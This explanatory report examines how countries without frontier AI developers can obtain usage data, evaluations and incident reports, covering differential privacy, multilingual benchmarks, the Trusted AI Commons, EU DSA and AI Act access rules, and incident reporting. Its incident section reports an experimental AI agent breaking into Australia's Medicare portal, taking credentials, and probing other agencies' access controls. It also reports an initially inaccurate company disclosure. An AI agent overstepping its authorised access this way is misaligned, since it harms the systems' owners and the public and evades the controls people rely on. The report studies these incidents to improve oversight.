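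For a count, the company can meet this condition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that one record can change the count. One conversation changes a count of conversations by 1, so at an ε of 0.1 the scale is 10. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 14.

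The noise is the same size whatever the count, so its importance depends on how large the country is.

| True count | Typical error at ε = 0.1 | Typical error at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.014% | less than 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 35% | 1.8% |

The noise barely affects the figure for a large country, but a country with 40 conversations could easily have a published figure anywhere between 10 and 70.

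Adding noise is still better for small states than setting a threshold. A minimum of 200 conversations would exclude the country with 100, whereas differential privacy at an ε of 0.1 would give it a figure typically off by 14%. A ministry can use that figure if it knows the size of the error, so the company has to publish the amount of noise in a form that non-specialists can use. Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025), in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, wrote documentation of this kind for Wikipedia page-view data and studied how people used it.

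OpenAI uses noise as well as thresholds. For the first version of Signals, it set ε at 2, a much looser limit, since e² is about 7.4. It drew the noise from a bell curve, which requires a second parameter, δ, a small amount added to the right-hand side of the inequality. One message could affect as many as 21 of the published sets of statistics, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each, so the overall sensitivity was √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87. With δ at one in 100,000, OpenAI's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 14 messages. The company then reduces this noise, because drawing only a small sample of messages already makes it uncertain whether any given message is in the data.

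At that level, sample size is probably a bigger problem for small states than the noise. A country with 0.01% of use would have about ten messages in a monthly sample of 100,000, too few to divide by topic even if OpenAI published exact counts.

OpenAI's privacy guarantee also applies to each message rather than each person, so someone who sends 30 messages about an illness has weaker protection than someone who sends one. Protecting the whole person would make the statistics for small states much less accurate. If one user could contribute up to 20 conversations, the sensitivity would be 20, and at an ε of 0.1 the Laplace noise would have a standard deviation of about 283, nearly three times the true count for a country with 100 conversations.

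A company could publish usage figures for small states without exposing individual users by sampling more heavily in countries with little use, or by combining several months of data. Twelve months of 40 conversations each make 480, and because independent errors partly cancel out, the typical error at an ε of 0.1 falls from 35% to about 10%. The company could also publish one combined figure for Swahili speakers in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. These methods take extra work for markets that bring in little money, and the New Delhi pledge as reported does not set a minimum level of country detail.

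### Tests in more languages

The language pledge relates more closely to risk than the usage pledge does. Companies agreed to improve how they evaluate their models across languages and cultures, and to collaborate on tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring method) for languages that existing tests cover poorly.

Bhatia and colleagues describe weaknesses in existing tests. They cite a Microsoft Research survey that found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Test writers often translate questions from English, and the translated questions can miss what people actually ask. For example, tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated American health test may not cover the symptoms that worry Indian users. Few tests are specific to a field such as reproductive health.

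There are better methods than translating an English list. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, built an evaluation suite called Samiksha with help from India's community health workers. These workers knew which words patients use and how long they like answers to be, which a translator would not know. Anthropic has announced evaluations with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI.

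According to published accounts, the companies promised to publish usage statistics and to strengthen their evaluations, but not to publish the evaluation results. A developer could test its model in Swahili, find twice as many dangerous answers as in English, and withhold the result without breaking the pledge. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to tell the communities that helped with the tests what has improved. They also want evaluators to be independent of the developers and protected from legal threats over good-faith research. Governments have jointly run some multilingual tests, but only on a few models.

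### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons is meant to help countries do such testing themselves. Its premise is that governments broadly agree on what responsible AI means but often lack the technical resources to put it into practice. CPPR describes it as an open repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The repository is "federated", so contributors can presumably maintain their own tools instead of handing them to a central owner. Anyone may use it, though its designers meant it especially for poorer countries.

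India hosts a small secretariat, and an informal steering group meets twice a year. By February 2026, 22 countries and the UN children's agency UNICEF had endorsed the Commons. The countries included Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The United States had endorsed the summit's general declaration, but its delegation said in New Delhi that it rejected global governance of AI. Its absence does little harm to a library of free software, but would matter much more if the Commons ever sought data from American companies.

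The founders, including the OECD, the UK AI Security Institute, Mozilla and the French developer Mistral AI, began by inviting people to submit open-source tools for measuring and monitoring AI safety by 31 March 2026. They planned to add the best submissions to the OECD's existing online catalogue and to use them in building the Commons.

This could save the East African ministry a good deal of time. It could take a medical benchmark, have Swahili-speaking nurses rewrite the questions, and run the test with a ready-made grading tool instead of writing its own software. CPPR gives a similar example of officials in Nigeria or Tanzania who want to check an AI system for fairness before their government buys it.

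The tools' usefulness depends on how much access the ministry has to the model. If clinics run a model with public weights on their own machines, the ministry can use every tool in the repository, including those that examine the model's internal workings. With a closed model, it has only black-box access, and it cannot use the tools on a model that the developer offers only to selected organisations. The Commons therefore helps most with models that are already the most open. That help is still worthwhile because these include the small models that did worst in Hausa.

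Because the benchmarks are open, developers can download them too, and the questions may leak into training data. The steering group could release some questions only to approved testers, but the Commons would then need a procedure for vetting testers, which would be a lot of work for a small secretariat.

Tools also cannot supply facts that only a developer has, such as usage figures and the results of its own tests. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* adds that technical tools are too narrow without reform of the institutions and laws around them. In CPPR's view, the Commons risks remaining just a repository unless there is a binding agreement to audit systems in use.

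India is well placed to connect the two schemes because it drew up the companies' commitments and hosts the secretariat of the Commons. It could ask the signatories to deposit their multilingual test results alongside the tools, or to give countries that endorsed the Commons free access for testing, though the companies could refuse.

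## European law: data that regulators and approved researchers can demand

The New Delhi pledge is voluntary, but the European Union has two laws that require AI companies to hand over data and let the authorities fine those that refuse. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, lets regulators and approved researchers demand data on how the largest services affect society. The AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents about general-purpose AI models and access to the models themselves.

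The EU has no frontier developer. Mistral AI in France comes closest, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places it below the frontier, based on estimates of the computation it uses for training. With the two laws, states that host no frontier developer are therefore trying to gain a legal right to data they would otherwise have to request.

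### Which AI services the Digital Services Act covers

The DSA's data rules apply only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they average more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot on the list (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so in early December 2026 nobody could yet use the DSA to get data from it.

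ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). But ChatGPT answers many questions without searching the web. For example, a parent who asks about a child's fever may get an answer from the model alone. If the DSA designation covers only the search function, researchers might be unable to access that conversation.

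The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the chatbot's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the chatbot might still be covered, because a company must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and chat could count as one. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, and OpenAI could make the same distinction.

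OpenAI could also challenge the designation in court, but Amazon and the clothing retailer Zalando both lost such challenges in the EU's General Court and have appealed. The court rejected a third challenge in October 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Amazon won a temporary suspension of its duty to publish information about advertisers, but a higher court overturned the suspension. A lawsuit by OpenAI would therefore not necessarily delay researchers' requests.

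The Commission had added no other chatbot by mid-October. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* quotes a Commission statement indicating that an AI model can also come under the law as part of a service already on the list. Google's AI summaries, which appear above its search results, are an example. A separate app such as Claude would come under the law only if it had enough European users of its own and fit the definition of a platform or a search engine.

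### How a request travels from researcher to company

Article 40 of the DSA, reproduced in *Art. 40 DSA* by the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman, lets the Commission and the authority in the country where a company has its European base demand data from that company. They can also require the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. They may use what they receive only to check whether the company is complying with the DSA, so they could not pass a file on Swahili health advice to Kenya's government as a favour.

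Researchers have two routes to data. One is for data that anybody can see on the service, and is open to people at non-profit organisations as well as academics. This route provides a great deal of material from a social network, but will probably yield little from ChatGPT because conversations with a chatbot are mostly private.

The other route gives only "vetted researchers" access to internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose who funds it and show that they can keep the data safe. They must also justify how much data they want and promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or a company's measures against them. The law lists harm to public health among these risks, so a study of dangerous medical advice would qualify.

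Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that handles applications. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country, which can give only an opinion, or to the one in the country where the company is based, which makes the decision. OpenAI's European base is in Dublin, so the decision would fall to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to check first whether public data would meet their needs.

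The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to reject an application or send the company a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the dates of access and the conditions. Companies must publish a catalogue of the data they hold, but researchers can also ask for data not listed in it. The regulation's examples of data they might request include records of what individual users saw and the results of tests on new features before launch. These examples were evidently written for social media, but a chatbot's safety tests before release seem to fit the second one.

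A company has 15 days to object, and only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the purpose of the request. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide, and weighs how likely and severe the harm would be and whether the conditions of access already prevent it.

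Under the regulation, commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal, so trade secrecy is a reason to change how researchers access data. For instance, a coordinator could move the work into a secure enclave. The enclave's operator would have to log who used it and provide enough computing power for the project, which would help universities that could not afford their own.

A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and the mediator cannot overrule it. The company can also go to court at any point.

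Together, these stages can take about 33 weeks: 16 for the 80 working days, about four for the objection and the reply, and 13 for the 65 working days of mediation. Researchers who applied for ChatGPT data in the first week of January 2027 might wait until late August for their request to be settled, or longer if the coordinator extended its own deadline. OpenAI may well have replaced the model by then. The delay would matter less for a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over several years.

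### Requests, refusals and fines so far

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since the end of October 2025. Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague on the day the application website opened. They requested TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over risks to elections, and two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure.

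The Irish regulator rejected Goanta and Iamnitchi's request for data on 19 February 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the request failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers had not given enough detail about data security or about why they needed the data and the period they asked for. They had also not proved that they worked at a university, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

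Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, but now consider it a legal procedure that requires a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. These requirements are reasonable for sensitive data, but they favour large, well-funded universities. Ireland is also a bottleneck, because most of the very large platforms have their European base there and one national regulator must handle the requests.

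The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Some of the applications concerned AI features. At about that time, the Dublin law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that it was still expecting the Irish regulator's first reasoned request to a company.

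AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, submitted an application concerning AI in the first week of the new rules. It asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI summary. Only Google has these figures, which would show whether the summaries are depriving news sites of readers. In September 2026 Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this investigation. If so, this is one of the first successful applications, though the findings are not yet known.

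The Commission has taken firmer action over public data, where the duty has applied for longer. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including the duty to give researchers access to public data. This was the first fine under the DSA, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Chinese-owned marketplace AliExpress avoided a fine by making binding commitments. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were also breaking the duty to give researchers access (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025).

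These cases move slowly. The Commission published its preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and approved the company's plan to comply two years later, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the Commission announced commitments from Meta on users' reports and complaints in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, but these do not resolve the dispute over researchers' access.

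The US government announced in September 2026 that it would join Musk's attempt to have the fine overturned, as reported in Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The case covers more than research data, and the US government has no authority over the European court hearing it. But US involvement makes it politically harder for the Commission to fine an American company, and OpenAI will come under the same rules in January.

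### What the AI Act lets the Commission see

The AI Act applies to models regardless of which service they appear in or how many users they have. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, the sources of its training data, and the amount of computation used to train it. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can ask for this documentation. The developer must also give a shorter set of documents to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training data.

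Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, have stricter duties. They must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. According to Schwab and colleagues, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

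Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This could give it white-box access even if the developer objects. Article 93 allows the Commission to order safety measures or have a model withdrawn from the market. A company that refuses information or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

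The developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained these enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to make them comply. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, are separate from its rules for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in late July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

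Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Commission has used its new powers, because it can request information from a company without announcing it. There is also room for dispute about models that are not on general sale, such as Claude Mythos, which the EU tried to get tested in 2026.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) complained in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that there were no standards for evaluating general-purpose models, although the AI Act would attach legal consequences to the results. They cited a science exam on which the same model's scores varied noticeably over ten runs. They also pointed out that when Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, it did not account for how cheaply users could remove the model's safeguards.

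Paskov and colleagues propose a group of vetted independent researchers to maintain standards. One standard would be portability, meaning that another institution can run the same test on its own equipment. Portability could be more useful to countries outside the EU than the Commission's legal powers. If European experts released a test's software and at least some of its questions, Kenya's AI safety institute could repeat the test on any model it had access to, without anyone having to share a company's secrets.

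### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act's duties on systemic risk are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

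Signatories to the code agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They need not do so if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator after an early search. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. After release, companies should give outside evaluators free access for research on systemic risks, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

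This is deeper access than a ministry gets through a public interface, but the company still chooses the evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to be chosen again has a reason to soften criticism. The Commission could correct for this by appointing its own experts under Article 92, but that would take longer and probably lead to a legal dispute. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office as part of a longer report on the model. The company has to publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

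The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must look for other risks too, but a harm such as bad malaria advice to one patient is far from the code's main concerns. The AI Act is therefore more useful for finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, while the DSA is more useful for finding out what a chatbot tells sick people.

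### One dataset under both laws

Suppose OpenAI keeps a record of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers to health questions, broken down by language and country. The table shows who could see the record from January 2027, assuming the DSA designation covers the whole chatbot.

| Who wants the record | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, to check compliance with the DSA | Yes, if needed to check compliance with the AI Act |
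| University in the EU | Yes, if vetted and studying a risk in the EU | Only if the Commission appoints its staff as experts |
| University in Kenya | In principle, on the same terms | Only if the Commission appoints its staff as experts |
| Kenya's health ministry | No, but it can read the published research | Only under a confidentiality agreement with the EU |

The DSA does not require researchers to live in the EU. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, an analysis published by the University of Amsterdam, concludes that access is in principle open to anyone who meets the criteria, as long as the research concerns risks in the EU. A team in Nairobi would have no coordinator of its own and would apply directly to the one in Dublin, probably in English. If it wanted personal data, the request would also have to provide for a lawful transfer out of the EU, though simple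 counts should not raise that problem.

The team could propose a study of the health advice that Swahili speakers in Europe receive. If the same model serves users in Kenya, the failure rate would be informative there too. But the team could not get the number of Swahili health conversations in Kenya, because a study of risks in Europe does not need it. The health ministry would get a better estimate of how often answers are dangerous, but it still would not know how many Kenyans receive them.

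The ministry could not apply itself, since it is not a research organisation, though a public health institute attached to it might qualify as one. The ministry could read the team's results, because the DSA requires vetted researchers to publish them, which makes the law unusually helpful to outsiders. However, the underlying records would stay with the researchers, and Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that others may be unable to check findings based on data they are not allowed to see.

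The AI Act requires developers to document their tests and the results, but it does not clearly require a breakdown of medical errors by language. The European Commission might not receive one unless it asked and explained why it needed the data.

Once the Commission had the record, Article 78 would require it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The article allows the Commission and member states to exchange such information with regulators in other countries, but only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A government that wants European data on AI models would therefore need to negotiate an agreement and have a regulator that the EU trusts with confidential information. Britain or Japan could probably do this sooner than Kenya. The government would also have to persuade the Commission to share the data, and the Commission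 may not want to risk its relations with developers for another country's benefit.

### Whether European disclosure spreads

Defenders of European regulation often reply that the rules also help people elsewhere, because companies adopt them worldwide. This is called the Brussels effect, and the usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. To comply with it, companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent, and then had little reason to maintain weaker systems for other markets.

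Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that an AI company can sell an identical model everywhere and attach a full set of risk documents only in Europe. Building the model is the expensive part, so keeping two levels of paperwork costs little. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that for companies that have signed the Code of Practice, the European version becomes the global one, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is costly.

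The two arguments are compatible, because one is about documents and the other is about safety measures. If the code leads OpenAI to train a model to refuse requests for help with pathogens, users in Nairobi probably get the same refusals, but not the test results sent to the AI Office. Christoph therefore has the better case on disclosure, except where European law requires publication, since anyone in the world can read a summary of training data or a vetted researcher's article.

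OpenAI, for example, has published user numbers for ChatGPT search in the EU because the DSA requires them. Kenyans can read these public figures too, but the figures describe European users, and the DSA gives OpenAI no reason to count Kenyan ones.

Other countries could pass similar laws. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the more demanding duties for developers. But a company threatened with a fine in Kenya could leave that market at little cost. Leaving the EU would cost it more, because the EU has about 450 million people and many paying customers.

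Even the EU's position is open to doubt. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks that enforcement of the AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile and that countries without such companies should concentrate on how people use AI. The American intervention in X's case gives his view some support, but X submitted a plan to comply while still fighting the fine. If OpenAI gives vetted researchers useful data in 2027, that will be the best evidence so far that a non-host power can obtain data a frontier developer would prefer to keep.

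## Incident reports: who learns when an AI system causes harm

A regulator or researcher who uses European law to demand data has to know what to ask for, but the people affected by an AI incident may not know that anything has happened. In 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out for almost twelve weeks.

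### The Medicare breach

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of a breach of Medicare's statistics service. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into the non-public part of the service, where it ran commands and took internal files and credentials as well as aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

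A minister later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what. Dates are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
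| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know either. It began searching its billions of old training and evaluation runs only after the Hugging Face breach in July. Without that earlier incident, Australia might never have heard about the one that affected it.

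OpenAI's delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI waited because it wanted to give a full account, and now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The account was still inaccurate after the wait. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but its public statement later that month lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI also sent the email at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours.

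The government caused the remaining delay. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. But it also found that Australia's procedures, which work well for malicious attacks, did not suit an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was anything new, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one agency's website.

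After the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the breach, he raised it in a speech at the UN and with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament in October. In November the government announced that it would set up an AI safety regulator (The Queenslander, *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, 2026) and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

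PM&C recommended *considering* compulsory reports, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty to report and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. PM&C also recommended encouraging frontier developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia, to maximise the government's leverage over them. A company has more to lose by ignoring a country's government if it has laboratories there.

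### Databases built from news

A government that hears nothing from a developer can consult public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database catalogues harms, including alleged ones, mostly from press coverage. The OECD's monitor automatically collects incidents from news reports. Neither can impose a reporting deadline or demand anyone's records, but anyone in any country can read them.

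Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and that the OECD monitor shows a sharper increase since January 2025. The Medicare breach is incident 1707 in the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* listing, with six reports.

A 55% increase in recorded incidents is weak evidence of a 55% increase in harm, because editors may just be running more stories about AI. Well-known companies and dramatic failures also get more coverage, as do, probably, countries with a large English-language press. If a chatbot tells a mother in rural Tanzania, in Swahili, the wrong dose of a malaria drug for her child, the mistake will almost certainly not reach either collection, even if the child dies, because nobody will connect the death with the chatbot.

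The dates can also mislead. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach under 18 June, the US date on which it happened, but the public didn't hear of it until late September. Anyone who counted June's incidents in August would have missed it. The latest months in such a series are therefore likely to look safer than they were.

### Compulsory reports in California and Europe

California's 2025 law SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to the law firm Freshfields, these include harm from a catastrophe, and unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model if either causes injury. They also include a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause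 more than $1 billion in damage.

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office is to publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. The law does not require anyone to notify the government of the country where the incident happened.

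New York has since copied California's definition. An earlier version of New York's law would have tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to a billion dollars in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it: two days for infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. act legal's *Serious incident reporting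 under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

Most AI systems in the world operate outside any incident reporting scheme. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI. The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, and those reports go to national authorities. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports or to publish them.

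The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a reportable incident under California's law. Nobody stole model weights, no one was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The agent got around a website's controls, not OpenAI's, and the published accounts do not describe it deceiving the company. The breach exposed a serious lack of control, but loss of control counts under the law only if it causes injury.

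It is less clear that European rules required a report. The breach might qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. But the AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, and this one was experimental and internal. The victim was also far from Europe. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, which also happened during an internal evaluation. The Institute for Law & AI doubts, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, that the Act compels such reports, so OpenAI may have reported the breach partly out of goodwill or caution.

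### What companies disclose themselves

Most of what outsiders know about the summer's incidents comes from the companies' own disclosures. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These accounts are valuable because they include events that no law clearly required OpenAI to report and that the victims might not have noticed.

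The company also decides what to disclose. Besides Medicare, OpenAI's agents reached three other Australian bodies. At the Victorian health department, they found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. At New South Wales's crime statistics bureau, a model retrieved operational logs through a public mapping tool. OpenAI concluded that the activity at the third body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, "seemed consistent with public access" and did not meet its criterion for disclosure. But the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, which its security staff would presumably have wanted to know.

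Smalley and Greig give two more examples of companies deciding for themselves what to disclose and when. OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face made the breach public. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but did not name them. Anthropic may have warned the organisations privately, but a government reading the announcement could not tell whether any of them was in its country.

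Separate accounts of incidents also don't show how often agents misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute gave a more useful kind of figure when it disclosed that agents in its own tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems and people in ten evaluation runs. OpenAI found its 19 cases by searching billions of runs, but dividing one number by the other wouldn't give a reliable rate, because most of those runs may have given the agent no opportunity to do harm, and the search may have missed some cases.

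The table compares the channels. The dates for the two laws assume that the breach was reportable and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August.

| Channel | Deadline | Who hears first | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | None | The public | No earlier than the press, on 24 September |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | California | By 27 August, but probably not reportable |
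| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Two to 15 days under the code | The AI Office in Brussels | By 17 August if a serious cybersecurity breach, but doubtful |
| OpenAI's own disclosure | None | Whomever OpenAI chooses | Services Australia, on 10 September |

Even if both laws had applied and OpenAI had met every deadline, California and EU officials would have known about the incident in August, and neither would have had a duty to tell the Australian government.

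### What the Californian and European rules miss

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether reporting rules cover the incidents they are meant to cover. Borrowing from public health, finance and aviation, they drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident should concern other countries. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is and whether it can cross borders. They applied the criteria to ten incidents and found that five called for international coordination, two for a warning or other help to other states, and three for neither. They then used the results to look for gaps in SB 53 and the AI Act.

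The main gap in both laws is that they mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model help someone design a weapon but have no way of knowing what that person does next. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". The same problem arises when a model gives dangerous advice about malaria, because the developer has a record of the answer and a clinic sees the sick child, but neither can link the two. In SB 53, only the clause on deceptive models applies without proof of harm. Public health rules are stricter, since a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

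No binding AI rule requires reports of near misses either. Aviation authorities investigate serious ones because the same fault may cause a crash next time, and they do so on the principle of not assigning blame. The agents' failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare was such a near miss. Information Age's timeline places it just before the agent turned to Medicare.

Reporting rules also miss clusters of small incidents. At the peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but the total harm was severe. SB 53 doesn't provide for adding such incidents together, and the AI Act mentions harm spreading at scale but not how to detect it. An EU law called DORA already requires banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause. Under a similar rule for AI agents, OpenAI would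 have had to report its Australian breaches and the one at Hugging Face together if they shared a cause, such as weak limits on internet access during training.

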